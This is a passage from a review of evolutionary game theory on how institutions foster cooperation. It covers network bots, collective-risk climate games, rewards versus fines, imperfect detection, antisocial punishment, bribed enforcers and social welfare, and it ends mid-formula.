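Neutral bots work by reducing each player's human contacts, which makes it easier for cooperators to form clusters. Reciprocating bots also reward cooperation, so the institution needs fewer of them. With four neighbours and a b/c of 3.5, as in the main example of Fu and colleagues, the minimum share of bots is 17% if they are neutral and 5% if they reciprocate. With b = 2 and c = 1, these minimums rise to 67% and 33%.

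Adding bots raises cooperation only up to a point. According to the formulas for the main example, the long-run level of cooperation among the human players is 42% without bots. It peaks at about 78% when 41% of players are reciprocating bots, then falls to 55% when 90% are. With neutral bots, cooperation peaks at 56%, when they make up about 48% of players. If there are too many bots, most people have no more than one human neighbour to copy, so it no longer matters which behaviour earns more. Simulations agreed well with the formulas when bots made up less than half of the network.

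Fu and colleagues also simulated agents based on large language models, using more complicated rules and more realistic networks. They again found a minimum and a best number of agents.

Bots are not necessarily a free alternative to payments, and Fu and colleagues do not specify what they cost. When a reciprocating bot cooperates, whoever runs it presumably bears the cost c. This may still be cheaper than cash, because the recipient gets a larger benefit, b. Neutral bots avoid this cost, but they take the place of people who could have benefited one another. *Unbiased third-party bots lead to a tradeoff between cooperation and social payoffs* (2024) reports that bots can also crowd out clusters of cooperators and leave less cooperation than there would be without them.

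The review *A new sociology of humans and machines* (2024) reports mixed results from experiments with people. A few hidden bots that always cooperated sometimes raised cooperation, especially when they were spread widely through the network. In another experiment, hidden bots had no effect, whether they always cooperated or reciprocated. A single bot raised cooperation by openly suggesting that people connect with cooperators and drop defectors. The model of Fu and colleagues has a fixed network, so it cannot represent the effect of such suggestions.

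### What the institution has to know

The rules differ in how much information they require:

| Rule | What the institution must know |
|---|---|
| Pay every cooperator | Who cooperates |
| Pay until cooperation is common enough | Who cooperates, and how many do in total |
| Pay cooperating hubs | Who cooperates, and how many contacts they have |
| Pay cooperators with defecting neighbours | Who cooperates, and who meets whom |
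| Pay just enough to overtake nearby defectors | All of the above, and what everyone earns |
| Place reciprocating bots at random | b/c and the typical number of contacts, to choose how many bots to use |

Neither Han and colleagues nor Cimpeanu and colleagues include the cost of collecting this information. A social media platform may be able to count each person's contacts at almost no cost, but learning how those contacts behave takes more work. However, an institution that already rewards every cooperator only needs to add a map of who meets whom to adopt the neighbourhood rule.

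In the grid example with the Fermi rule, the neighbourhood rule saves about 1.9 million, and the grid has 20,000 links between neighbours. Mapping the links would be worthwhile if it cost no more than about 94 per link, which equals about 31 payments. This limit would be lower if contacts changed and the institution had to update the map.

People who learn how the rule works may also change their behaviour to qualify for payments. *Does Spending More Always Ensure Higher Cooperation?* mentions this possibility but does not model it. With a payment of 5.2 on the grid, for example, cooperators would have good reason to keep a defector nearby, because a cooperator earns 8.2 with one defecting neighbour but 4 if all four neighbours cooperate.

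## Group targets and the risk of collective loss

In the donation and public goods games, each contribution helps others by the same amount, however many people contribute. Other joint efforts succeed only if enough people take part, and researchers who study climate policy often model these with the collective-risk game. Each of n players holds an endowment B and can contribute a fraction c of it. If at least M players contribute, everyone keeps what they have left. If fewer do, everyone loses it with probability p. Nobody gets their contribution back in either case.

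### The first experiment

Milinski and colleagues tested a version of this game in 2008, in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change*. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* describes the design. Groups of six played ten rounds. Each player started with €40 and could put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund each round. The group had to collect €120, an average of €2 per player per round. If it fell short, the players lost their remaining money with a probability of 90%, 50% or 10%. The last two columns show each player's expected earnings.

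| Risk of loss | Groups that reached the target | If nobody contributes | If everyone gives a fair share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5 of 10 | €4 | €20 |
| 50% | 1 of 10 | €20 | €20 |
| 10% | 0 of 10 | €36 | €20 |

When the risk of loss was 10%, the groups had no financial reason to try to reach the target. When it was 90%, reaching the target was worth €16 per person, yet half the groups failed.

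### When a contribution makes the difference

Santos and Pacheco (2011), in *Risk of collective failure provides an escape from the tragedy*, developed an evolutionary version of the game, in which each player makes a single decision to contribute or not. In a group that misses its target, a defector keeps (1 − p)B on average and a cooperator keeps (1 − p)B − cB. (This slightly overstates a cooperator's loss, because someone who has given away cB no longer has the whole of B to lose.)

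A player's contribution changes the outcome only if exactly M − 1 of the other n − 1 players contribute. It then saves the player pB on average, but it costs cB in every case. If a fraction x of a very large population cooperates, the cooperator's advantage is therefore

pB × C(n − 1, M − 1) × x^(M−1) × (1 − x)^(n−M) − cB,

where C(n − 1, M − 1) is the number of ways to choose M − 1 people from n − 1. When few people cooperate, a contribution is probably wasted, and when nearly everyone does, it is probably unnecessary. In between, it may be worth making.

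Suppose groups of six need three contributors, B is 1, c is 0.1 and the risk of loss is 50%. If x is the share of cooperators, the advantage of cooperating is 5x²(1 − x)³ − 0.1, which is zero when x is about 20% or 63%. Cooperation dies out if the share starts below 20%, but settles at about 63% if it starts above that. These figures are calculated from the formula, not taken from published results.

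| Risk p | Share of cooperators needed at the start | Stable share of cooperators | Groups that succeed in the stable state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Cooperation always dies out | 0% | 0% |
| 0.3 | 34% | 46% | 58% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 63% | 86% |
| 0.9 | 13% | 72% | 95% |

In this game, a temporary incentive can have a lasting effect. Suppose the risk is 50% and only 1% of people cooperate. An institution that pays each cooperator 0.2 until cooperation reaches 21% spends about 0.32 in total per member of the population, or roughly three contributions each. It can then stop paying, and cooperation will continue to rise. In the donation game, cooperation would start to fall as soon as the payments stopped. In a finite population, however, cooperation could eventually fall back below 20% by chance, and the institution would have to resume payments.

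The tipping point also depends on people knowing the target. *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) found in theory and experiments that people cooperate to avoid a dangerous threshold if they know where it is, but that cooperation collapses if they do not. The formula shows why. If the required number of contributors is equally likely to be anything from one to six, a contribution has a 1/6 chance of deciding whether the group meets the target, whatever the others do. The advantage of cooperating is then 0.5/6 − 0.1, or about −0.017, so defection always gives the higher payoff. *Which risk scenarios can drive the emergence of costly cooperation?* (Hagel, Abou Chakra and colleagues, 2016) likewise found that the way risk falls as contributions rise strongly affects whether groups can cooperate.

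### Rewards to start cooperation, fines to raise it

In *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas*, Góis, Santos and colleagues (2019) added an institution that gives each group a fixed budget for rewards or fines, as in the model of Chen and colleagues. They simulated a population of 50 in groups of ten, with c = 0.1. Rewards mainly reduced the number of cooperators needed to start cooperation. Fines hardly changed that number but raised the level of cooperation once it was established.

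The example with groups of six shows how large these effects can be when the risk is 50% and the budget is 0.018 per head, which gives each group a pot slightly larger than one contribution. The results again come from the formulas for a very large population.

| Use of the budget | Share of cooperators needed at the start | Stable share of cooperators | Groups that succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 63% | 86% |
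| Fines only | 16% | 76% | 97% |
| Rewards only | Almost none | 68% | 92% |
| Rewards below one half, fines above | Almost none | 76% | 97% |

Rewards remove the tipping point because a lone cooperator collects the whole reward budget. Fines also make full cooperation stable, but the population reaches it only if more than about 97% already cooperate. If contributions had no effect on the risk of disaster, a policy that switches from rewards to fines would need a budget of about 0.051 per head to establish cooperation. The shared risk cuts that budget by about two thirds.

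Góis and colleagues prove that if rewards and fines are equally efficient, the best point to switch is still 50% cooperation, whatever the risk or the target. But the benefit of switching depends on both. When groups of ten needed only three contributors, rewards alone did almost as well as switching. When they needed seven and the risk was low, the institution had to combine rewards and fines because neither worked well alone.

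In simulations with a target of three and a low risk, switching from rewards to punishments too late did much less harm than switching too early. An institution that faces a low risk and is unsure how many people cooperate should therefore continue with rewards for longer. At high risk, switching early was slightly safer.

### One global institution or many local ones

Góis and colleagues assume that the institution already has its money. In *A bottom-up institutional approach to cooperative governance of risky commons*, Vasconcelos, Santos and Pacheco (2013) let players fund it themselves through a form of pool punishment. Their population of 100 formed groups of four, each of which needed three contributors. Punishers contributed 0.1 and also paid a tax of 0.03 towards an institution that fined defectors 0.3.

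A global institution fined every defector in the population, but only if at least 25 of the 100 players were punishers. A local institution needed just one punisher in a group of four and fined only the defectors in that group. Both therefore required a quarter of their members to pay. The shares of groups that reached their target were as follows:

| Risk of loss | Global institution | Local institutions |
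|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.05% | 56.6% |
| 0.5 | 95.3% | 97.6% |

At the higher risk, most groups succeeded without any institution. At the lower risk, the difference between local and global institutions arose largely because local enforcement can begin with few punishers. If 13% of a large population are punishers, a defector in a group of four has about a one in three chance of meeting one. The expected fine is then about 0.1, which cancels the saving from not contributing. A global institution imposes no fines until 25% of people support it.

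The global institution was also harder to maintain. Once nearly everyone contributed, second-order free riders replaced punishers until fewer than 25 punishers were left. Fines then stopped and defectors returned. With local institutions, the population tended to settle at many cooperators and enough punishers to keep defectors out. More frequent random changes of behaviour helped both kinds of institution.

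The model leaves out most of the cost of enforcement. A single punisher's tax of 0.03 can pay for fines of 0.3 on three defectors, a total of 30 times the money raised. If imposing a fine cost as much as the fine, as in Perc's model, one punisher could not fund even one fine. The advantage of local institutions might then be smaller, because it depends on the power of a single punisher.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also found that large groups cooperate less easily than small ones, so they suggest that countries first make agreements in small blocs. *Economic experiments support Ostrom's polycentric approach to mitigating climate change* tested this idea on groups of nine, which had to collect €180 in ten rounds. Groups divided into three subgroups of three did better than those that played as a single unit.

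### Rewards that players fund themselves

Sun, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Combination of institutional incentives for cooperative governance of risky commons*, replaced the punishers with "executors", whose tax could fund fines on defectors, rewards for all contributors, or both. They kept the other settings of Vasconcelos and colleagues. At a risk of 0.2, local institutions that only fined defectors again led to success in 56.6% of groups. Those that only paid rewards raised this to 99.87%. Adding fines to the rewards lowered the success rate.

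Rewards can sustain the institution because executors guarantee their own reward. An executor pays a tax of 0.03 and always receives 0.3. A cooperator pays no tax but receives the reward only if at least one of the other three members is an executor. By this calculation, executors and cooperators do equally well when about 54% of contributors are executors, so neither displaces the other. Under fines, executors gain nothing from their tax once the defectors are gone.

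But these rewards need outside funding. At that mixture, each player receives about 0.29 on average and pays about 0.016 in tax, so the institution hands out roughly 18 times what it collects. Sun and colleagues place no limit on spending. They also tested incentives that grew with the number of executors, multiplied by an enhancement factor. Rewards still did better than fines, both locally and globally, but improved cooperation less than before.

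*A new electoral bottom-up model of institutional governance* (Garrido, Santos and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards and fines under tighter funding. Groups of eight needed six contributors to succeed. An institution formed if at least two members paid a tax of 0.03 each, and every unit of tax produced two units of rewards or fines. In one version, taxpayers voted on whether to reward contributors or fine defectors, and a tie split the money between the two. The table shows how high the risk had to be for half of the groups to succeed.

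| Local institution | Risk needed |
|---|---|
| None | 0.755 |
| Fines only | 0.695 |
| Rewards only | 0.675 |
| Taxpayers vote | 0.640 |

Rewards were still better than fines, but only slightly. The vote helped because it gave the population two ways out of defection. The population usually escaped because more people came to favour rewards, but about a sixth of the time it escaped because more came to favour fines. Sun and colleagues found no benefit from combining rewards and fines, probably because their executors all applied the same fixed mixture. In Garrido and colleagues' model, each group can choose a different instrument.

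### Incentive costs when the payoff gap varies

Duong and Han's expected-cost function assumes a constant payoff gap. In the games that Duong and colleagues study, the gap varies with the level of cooperation. The average gap still determines the minimum payment, but the total cost also depends on which levels of cooperation have a large gap.

Two simple games show the difference. In the stag hunt, cooperating pays best if others cooperate. In the hawk-dove game, also called the snowdrift game, it pays best if others defect. Duong and colleagues use the following payoffs:

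| | Both cooperate | Cooperate alone | Defect against a cooperator | Both defect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 3 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Hawk-dove | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

In a population of ten, the gap in the stag hunt rises from −1.11 when there is one cooperator to 0.67 when there are nine. In the hawk-dove game, it falls from 0.67 to −1.11. The average gap is −0.22 in both, so both need the same minimum payment. With a selection intensity of 1 and a target of 99% of the time in full cooperation, this is 0.73. Solving the equations with long-run starting weights gives very different costs per episode:

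| | Rewards | Fines |
|---|---|---|
| Stag hunt | 106 | 17 |
| Hawk-dove | 471 | 185 |

Nearly all episodes begin with a lone defector among cooperators. In the stag hunt, this defector already earns less than the others and soon disappears. In the hawk-dove game, the defector earns more than the others even after the incentive, so defection often spreads and the population stays mixed for longer, with the institution paying throughout.

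The game also determines whether a larger payment can lower the total cost. In simulations by Duong and colleagues, the cost of rewards in the hawk-dove game always rose with the payment. In the stag hunt, costs rose to a peak as the payment grew, fell sharply and then levelled off. Costs in the collective-risk game rose, fell and rose again under strong selection, and this pattern was clearer when the risk of loss was high.

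In a very large population, the cooperator's advantage in the collective-risk game, averaged over all levels of cooperation, is pB/n − cB, whatever the target M. With groups of six, a risk of 50% and a contribution of 0.1, this is again −0.017. With a payment of 0.017, the population would therefore spend equal time in full cooperation and full defection. Without the risk of disaster, the payment would have to be 0.1.

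But full cooperation is a poor measure of success in this game. Without incentives, the example has a stable state at 63% cooperators, in which 86% of groups already reach their target. An institution that pays until everyone cooperates may spend a lot to win over the last few contributors, whom most groups do not need.

### Fines and group size in the laboratory

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2016), in *Assessing the impact of costly punishment and group size*, tested fines in a collective-risk game with 720 students in China, who played in groups of two, five or ten. Each student started with 20 units and could give 0, 1 or 2 in each of ten rounds. The group had to collect an average of 10 units per member, or everyone in it faced a 50% risk of losing what they had left.

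In each round, the experimenters imposed a 3-unit fine, with a fixed probability, on anyone who gave nothing. Each fine cost the group 1 unit, split equally among all members. The table shows average contributions per person over the whole game.

| Group size | No fines | Certain fines |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.6 | 10.0 |
| 5 | 4.8 | 10.2 |
| 10 | 4.0 | 10.3 |

Without fines, contributions fell as groups got larger. Guaranteed fines removed this disadvantage, and every group of ten reached its target. Larger groups still did worse when fines were uncertain, and they needed more reliable enforcement than smaller ones. Only 16 groups of ten took part across all conditions, so the results for that size are tentative.

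Fines that were likely but not certain had surprisingly little effect. Giving nothing saved 1 unit, so a 40% chance of losing 3 should have been enough to deter it. Yet students gave nothing 97 times when the chance was 40% and 86 times when it was 60%, compared with 18 times at 80% and 4 times at 100%. Students who gave nothing also underestimated the danger, expecting a fine only 22% of the time when the chance was 60%.

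Dong and colleagues concluded from their public goods experiments that the mere possibility of a fine sustained contributions. Jiang and colleagues' results suggest that a fine has to be almost certain, at least when a group must meet a target. As the chance of a fine rose, fewer students gave 2 units and more gave exactly 1, the smallest contribution that avoided a fine. A group in which everyone gave 1 unit still met its target, but if one member gave nothing, nobody had given extra to make up for it.

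### From the game to climate agreements

Governments cannot easily copy the fines in these models. No authority stands above sovereign states, and a country can refuse to join an agreement that might punish it. Góis and colleagues consider sanctions practically impossible to enforce globally, which makes the success of rewards in their model encouraging. But rewards cost money, and countries can leave others to pay for them too. Góis and colleagues suggest that the funding for developing countries under the Paris agreement could be a start.

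The models also set the same endowment and expected contribution for every player. *Resource heterogeneity leads to unjust effort distribution in climate change mitigation* used Milinski and colleagues' game at a risk of 90%, but gave players in some groups unequal starting sums of €20 to €60. If everyone paid €20, the poorest player would have nothing left to protect, while the richest would keep €40. Poorer players still contributed a disproportionate share, and *When Fairness Is Not Enough* reports a similar result. An institution that fines everyone who contributes less than a uniform amount could worsen this inequality.

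*Co-evolution of risk and cooperation in climate policies under wealth inequality* points out that most models also keep the risk fixed, whereas countries revise their view of the danger as policies and their effects change. If successful cooperation makes the danger seem smaller, the population could fall below its tipping point again.

Finally, the evolutionary models form new groups at random from a large population, and players copy those who earn more. Countries, however, deal with the same neighbours and trading partners for decades, and each can work out how its decision will affect the others. They can also reward or punish one another by linking a climate agreement to another that members want to keep, such as one on trade. A game with a single decision leaves out this option.

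## Missed defectors, wrong targets and bribed enforcers

Some defectors escaped their fines in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, but in most cost models the institution sees every act, never fines the wrong person and cannot be bribed. Without these assumptions, fines have to be larger and enforcement costs more.

### Missed defectors

Suppose the institution catches each defector with probability p and then imposes a fine F. A defector loses pF on average, so the payoff gap rises from δ to δ + pF. Cooperators have the advantage only if

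p × F > −δ,

which means that the detection probability times the fine must exceed the gain from defecting. In the reference case that gain is 1.02, so an institution that catches one defector in four needs a fine above 4.08. To keep everyone cooperating 99% of the time at β = 0.1, it needs a fine of 5.92 instead of 1.48.

An institution that catches only a quarter of defectors spends the same on fines, because it fines people a quarter as often but each fine is four times as large. However, it also has to pay for inspections, and because it cannot know in advance who defects, it has to inspect cooperators too, even when no defectors are left. If it inspects 25 of the 100 people at each update, at a cost of 0.1 each, it spends 2.5 per update. Over 10,000 updates between episodes, that adds up to 25,000, about as much as the fines cost in the earlier calculation.

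An institution can save money by inspecting less often and imposing larger fines. In *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968, Becker (1974) looks for the policy that minimises the total cost of harm from offences, catching and convicting offenders, and punishing them. If offenders care only about the average penalty, halving the probability of detection and doubling the fine leaves the number of offences unchanged and saves on detection. The cheapest policy is then a very high fine with a probability of detection close to zero. The argument is even stronger for offenders who dislike risk.

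Making penalties harsher while convicting fewer offenders fails for offenders who like risk, because a higher chance of conviction deters them more than a harsher penalty does. Becker cites estimates for seven serious crimes in the United States in which the probability of conviction usually had the larger effect. He also mentions that judges or juries may be unwilling to convict.

Rare fines may also fail because of how people copy one another. The condition above assumes that people compare average payoffs. If they see only what someone earned in the latest round, most defectors look successful, since few of them have just paid a fine. A huge fine cannot make up for this, because the chance that anyone copies the fined defector cannot fall below zero. The Fermi rule gives the following results for the reference case with β = 0.1 and an average penalty of 1.48 in every row.

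| Detection probability | Fine | Time with everyone cooperating, if people compare averages | If people compare the latest round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2.96 | 99% | 99% |
| 10% | 14.8 | 99% | 94% |
| 5% | 29.6 | 99% | 32% |
| 1% | 148 | 99% | 0.03% |

Fines also cannot take more than the offender has. In *When Transparency Backfires* (2026), for example, a group's leader can set a fine larger than a member's balance, but only the balance is deducted. If the most an offender can lose is W, the detection probability must exceed −δ/W to deter defection. When the gain from defecting (−δ) is 1.02, that is about 10% for someone who has 10 units and 20% for someone who has 5.

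Polinsky and Shavell (1991) show in *A Note on Optimal Fines When Wealth Varies Among Individuals* that when wealth differs, the best fine is generally less than the richest people own, and may be less than most people own. An institution that inspects often enough to deter people with little to lose doesn't need a ruinous fine for the rich. The effective fine can be even lower when offenders go unpunished or don't pay. In Punjab, unpunished fires and unpaid fines reduced the average fine of 5,000 rupees to roughly 850 rupees per fire counted.

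So far the institution has committed to a rate of inspection. Inspectors who decide for themselves whether to inspect create another difficulty, which economists study in the inspection game. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) describes a version in which an inspection costs the inspector k and earns a reward r if it uncovers a crime. Inspecting is worthwhile only if the crime rate is above k/r, and crime is worthwhile only if the inspection rate is below the gain from crime divided by the fine. In equilibrium, each rate equals its threshold.

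A higher fine therefore reduces inspections but not crime. If an inspection costs 1 and a discovery earns the inspector 5, the crime rate is 20% whatever the fine. If the criminal gains 1 from a crime, raising the fine from 4 to 10 lowers the inspection rate from 25% to 10%. To reduce crime, the institution has to make inspections cheaper or increase the reward for discoveries. This result assumes perfectly rational players who randomise their choices, and the paper presents evolution in finite populations as a way to resolve the paradox.

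### Fines on innocent people

An institution may also fine cooperators by mistake. If it fines each defector with probability p and each cooperator with probability q, both lose something, and the condition becomes

(p − q) × F > −δ.

Suppose an institution catches a share p = 60% of defectors and fines each of them 2. If it never fines cooperators, the average penalty for defecting is 1.2, which exceeds the gain of 1.02 from defecting. If it also fines a share q = 10% of cooperators, the average penalty for defecting is only 1.0 higher than for cooperating, so defecting is again more profitable. When q is as large as p, no fine can deter defection. The same formula applies to rewards that miss cooperators or go to defectors.

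A larger fine can restore the incentive, but it is expensive. With these error rates, a target of 99% cooperation requires a fine of 2.96. Accurate fines cost nothing while everyone cooperates, but here the institution wrongly fines ten people at every update. If imposing a fine costs as much as the fine itself, the institution spends about 30 per update, or about 296,000 over 10,000 updates. That is roughly 12 times the total for accurate fines without inspection costs, though still much less than the cost of rewarding everyone.

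If inspections become rarer and fines proportionally larger, cooperators still lose as much on average to wrongful fines, provided each inspection is as error-prone as before. The same total loss falls on fewer people.

Enforcers who profit from each fine have a reason to make such mistakes. In the experiment in *Profitable third-party punishment destabilizes cooperation*, groups did not recognise that paying punishers undermined cooperation. They responded by paying for severe punishment, which reduced cooperation further and left them worse off.

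### Punishing cooperators on purpose

Some people deliberately punish contributors, which researchers call antisocial punishment. Most models leave this out because paying to harm cooperators seems pointless. *Evolution of coordinated punishment to enforce cooperation from an unbiased strategy space* (García and Traulsen, 2019) lets players fund an institution that fines non-contributors, one that fines contributors, both or neither. The model otherwise resembles that of Sigmund and colleagues, including the option not to take part. Groups have five members, contributing costs 1, supporting an institution costs 0.7, and each supporter adds 1.5 to the fine on everyone the institution targets.

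Antisocial punishment lowers cooperation somewhat when players cannot see which institutions exist before they decide whether to contribute. In simulations with 50 players, cooperation fell by about 6 percentage points when antisocial punishment was added, while defection rose by about 4 points and the share who stayed out rose from 44% to 46%. Antisocial punishers never become common, but they are one more type that can invade a population of plain cooperators. The population still needs the option to stay out to escape from defection.

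If players can see the institutions, antisocial punishment no longer threatens cooperation. The population settles at a mixture of people who fund the prosocial institution and opportunists, who contribute only when it exists. One supporter is enough to establish it in a group. Supporters earn (r − 1)c − γ, where γ is the cost of support. Opportunists avoid that cost but earn nothing if their group has no supporter. If x is the share of opportunists, their average payoff is (r − 1)c(1 − x^(n−1)), and the two payoffs are equal when

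x = (γ/((r − 1)c))^(1/(n−1)).

With r = 3, this gives 77% opportunists and 23% supporters, and 73% of groups have an institution. If an institution needs two supporters, 43% of players support it and 72% of groups have one. By the formula, doubling the cost of support to 1.4 cuts the share of supporters to about 9% and the share of groups with an institution to 36%.

No single newcomer can displace this mixture as long as the fine exceeds the cost of contributing. A defector who funds an antisocial institution, for instance, still pays the prosocial institution's fine. The institution also doesn't need to fine second-order free riders, because opportunists who let too many others pay end up in groups where nobody contributes.

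The option to stay out then speeds up the move to cooperation but is not necessary for it. In a population of defectors, opportunists who would contribute under a prosocial institution behave like everyone else, because no such institution exists. They can therefore become common by chance, and the first person to support the institution then finds others ready to contribute. All this assumes that the institution works as intended once it is established.

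Antisocial punishment can also be self-defeating when people interact only with neighbours. Szolnoki and Perc (2017), in *Second-order freeriding on antisocial punishment restores the effectiveness of prosocial punishment*, simulated four types of players in groups of five on a grid: plain cooperators, plain defectors, cooperators who punish defectors, and defectors who punish cooperators. At r = 3.8, cooperators could survive in clusters without punishment, and antisocial punishers rarely survived.

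At r = 3, cooperators needed punishment to survive. When the only types were punishing cooperators and punishing defectors, the defectors won regardless of the size of the fine or the cost of imposing it. But with all four types present and a fine of 0.8 that cost 0.36 to impose, the punishing cooperators took over the entire grid.

Plain defectors made this possible. When they were near cooperators, they earned more than antisocial punishers because they did not bear the cost of punishing, so they advanced against the antisocial punishers. They formed a thin layer around the punishing cooperators, who advanced against them. If the cost of punishing is too low, plain defectors save too little for this to work, and antisocial punishers can win or all three types can coexist in cycles. If it is too high, cooperators die out. The effect does not occur when everyone interacts with everyone else.

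Punishers with good intentions may also punish the wrong people. In an experiment in *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* (Abbink, Gangadharan and colleagues, 2017), each unit that someone contributed returned only 0.8 units to their group of four, so the group did best when nobody contributed. People contributed 0.7 units a round when they couldn't punish each other and 3.4 when they could. They mostly punished those who gave less than the others, usually citing fairness or a wish to raise contributions. An institution that lets public opinion decide whom it punishes could make the same mistake.

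### Bribed enforcers

A defector who gets caught would rather pay a bribe than a larger fine. Becker's combination of rare inspections and harsh fines therefore makes even large bribes worth offering. Once enforcers accept bribes, deterrence depends on the probability of detection times the bribe, not the fine.

Abdallah, Sayed and colleagues (2013), in *Corruption Drives the Emergence of Civil Society*, add bribery to the model of Sigmund and colleagues. Their "corruptors" contribute nothing and pay the punishment pool a fee of 0.35 to escape its fines, while honest supporters pay 1 to the public good and 0.7 to the pool. Without corruptors, pool punishers take over. With them, the outcome depends on B, the amount that each pool punisher adds to the fine on everyone who does not pay into the pool:

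| Behaviour | Low B | High B |
|---|---|---|
| Peer punishers | 93% | 10% |
| Pool punishers | 1% | 35% |
| Corruptors | 1% | 19% |
| Non-participants | 2% | 20% |
| Defectors | 2% | 11% |
| Cooperators | 1% | 3% |

Harsher central punishment makes things worse because it also hits peer punishers, whose fines corruptors cannot escape with a bribe. The change occurs when a lone pool punisher costs each peer punisher more than the levy G. In a population of M with groups of N, that requires

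B > G(M − 1)/(N − 1),

or about 17 for 100 players in groups of five.

Abdallah and colleagues found that hybrid punishers, who contribute to the pool and also punish defectors directly, are a remedy. When this strategy is available, the population consists of hybrid punishers 96% of the time, even under harsh central punishment. But peer punishment under a weak pool does nearly as well, so the model does not explain why a population would want a strong central institution.

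An experiment with 274 people in Canada also found that powerful enforcers can do more harm once bribery is possible. Muthukrishna (2018), in *Corruption, Cooperation, and the Evolution of Prosocial Institutions*, describes this work with Francois and other colleagues. In each round of a public goods game, a randomly chosen leader could use tax money to punish members of the group. In the bribery version, members could offer the leader money, and the leader could accept it, punish them or do nothing. Contributions were 25% lower when bribery was possible. Strong leaders, who took three points from a member for each point of tax, were about twice as likely to accept bribes as weak leaders, who took one. A leader can earn more by collecting a small bribe from everyone than from a share of the public good.

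The researchers then tried two kinds of transparency. Members saw either only the leader's contribution, or everything the leader did and everyone's contributions and bribes. The table shows the changes in contributions, measured in standard deviations. The return is what each member received per unit contributed.

| Leader and return | Effect of allowing bribes | Effect of then showing the leader's contribution | Effect of then showing everything |
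|---|---|---|---|
| Weak, 0.3 | −0.21 | −0.10 | −0.01 |
| Strong, 0.3 | −0.53 | −0.01 | +0.47 |
| Weak, 0.6 | −0.39 | +0.09 | +0.24 |
| Strong, 0.6 | −0.57 | +0.13 | +0.32 |

Full transparency helped except where leaders were weak and the return was low. In those conditions, showing only the leader's contribution backfired, probably because members learned that leaders gave little. Making leaders contribute everything could also backfire there, although the researchers consider that result hard to interpret. Leaders changed at random every round, so none had a reputation to protect. Transparency may work better on enforcers who stay in office.

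It has a stronger effect in *Social evolution leads to persistent corruption* (Lee, Iwasa and colleagues, 2019), which models people who can refuse to deal with a corrupt enforcer. Two players of a donation game each pay a fee f to an umpire. An honest umpire fines defectors more than they gain by defecting, while a corrupt one accepts a bribe B smaller than that gain. Before paying the fee, players can pay h to learn whether the umpire is honest, and can then withdraw.

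When umpires are honest, checking them wastes money, so players stop. Corrupt umpires then spread, and defectors follow. This makes checking worthwhile again, and cooperators who check refuse to play under corrupt umpires. In Lee and colleagues' example, f and B are 0.2 and h is 0.1. If all umpires are corrupt, the players settle at 75% cooperators who check and 25% defectors who do not. A corrupt umpire then earns money only when two defectors meet, which averages 0.05 per game, whereas an honest one would earn 0.4. Honest umpires therefore return, and the cycle repeats.

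For honesty to pay at this point, checking must be cheap enough:

h < √(f(f + B)),

which is about 0.28 in the example. If random switches are rare and equally frequent among players and umpires, and imitation is strong, the long-run ratio of honest to corrupt umpires is 19N + 87 to 109, where N is the number of umpires. That means 72% are honest if there are 10 umpires, and 95% if there are 100. The size of the fine makes no difference as long as it deters defectors under an honest umpire. With more frequent random switches, the cycles can fade into a constant level of corruption.

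Paying enforcers is another possible remedy. *Evolving Righteousness in a Corrupt World* (Duéñez-Guzmán and Sadedin, 2012) models societies in which punishers can defect without being punished. In the model, small payments from cooperators to punishers can destabilise this corruption and allow honest punishment to spread. Payments had the opposite effect in the experiment on profitable punishment, perhaps because the bonus there did not depend on cooperation, whereas punishers paid by cooperators lose income when cooperation declines.

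## Cooperation levels, spending and total welfare

Most of the schemes so far are designed to secure a given level of cooperation for the least money, ignoring how rewards and fines affect the people who receive them. Fining defectors costs an institution little when there are few of them, but it also makes them poorer. *Cooperation versus social welfare* (Han, Song and colleagues, 2026) argues that institutions should instead maximize social welfare, which is the population's total payoff minus what the institution spends.

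### What rewards and fines do to the total

In the donation game, each cooperator gives up c and provides b to someone else, so i cooperators raise the total payoff by i(b − c). If the institution spends θ on each target and each unit changes the target's payoff by a, social welfare is

with rewards: i(b − c) − i(1 − a)θ

with fines: i(b − c) − (N − i)(1 + a)θ.

A reward with an efficiency of 1 has no direct effect on total welfare, because the recipient gains exactly what the institution spends. A fine lowers total welfare, because the defector and the institution both lose money that nobody receives.

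In the reference case (N = 100, b = 2 and c = 1), with 90 cooperators and a payment of 1.48, cooperation adds 90 to total welfare. Rewards cost the institution 133, but the cooperators receive all of it, so welfare is still 90. Fines cost the institution only 14.8, but the defectors lose another 14.8, which reduces welfare to 60.4. If only ten people cooperate, welfare is 10 with rewards and about −256 with fines.

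This comparison changes if some of the reward money goes to waste. Suppose rewards and fines are equally efficient and a fraction x of the population cooperates. Rewards then waste (1 − a)θ on each cooperator, while fines destroy (1 + a)θ for each defector, so rewards give higher welfare only if

a > 2x − 1.

With 90% cooperators, rewards are better if their efficiency exceeds 0.8. With fewer than half cooperating, they are better at any efficiency.

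The review *Exploring individual and organizational factors influencing cooperation in commons* mentions higher group payoffs as one reason some researchers prefer rewards to punishments.

### The payment that maximises welfare

In *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment*, Nguyen and colleagues look for the payment that maximises welfare in a finite population. They follow Duong and Han's approach, but add up welfare instead of spending over each episode, which runs from one random switch until the population is uniform again.

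The best payment is provably either zero or close to −δ/a, the payment that cancels the defectors' advantage. As the selection strength β increases, the best nonzero payment approaches this value at a rate of 1/(aβ) for rewards and log β/(aβ) for fines. In simulations, the best payment is zero under weak selection and jumps to near −δ/a once β passes a threshold.

For rewards to be worthwhile, their efficiency must also be high enough. At a payment of −δ/a, the waste per cooperator is (1 − a)(−δ)/a, which exceeds the b − c that a cooperator adds if a is below

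−δ/(b − c − δ).

This threshold is about 0.505 in the reference case. If a is above 1, however, welfare eventually rises without limit as the payment grows, because each unit spent creates more than one unit of payoff. The institution could then raise welfare by handing out money even if the payments had no effect on cooperation.

An institution may also have to meet a cooperation target. With an efficiency of a, a lone cooperator is e^(β(N−1)(δ+aθ)) times as likely to take over as a lone defector. For everyone to cooperate at least a share ω of the time, this ratio must be at least ω/(1 − ω), so

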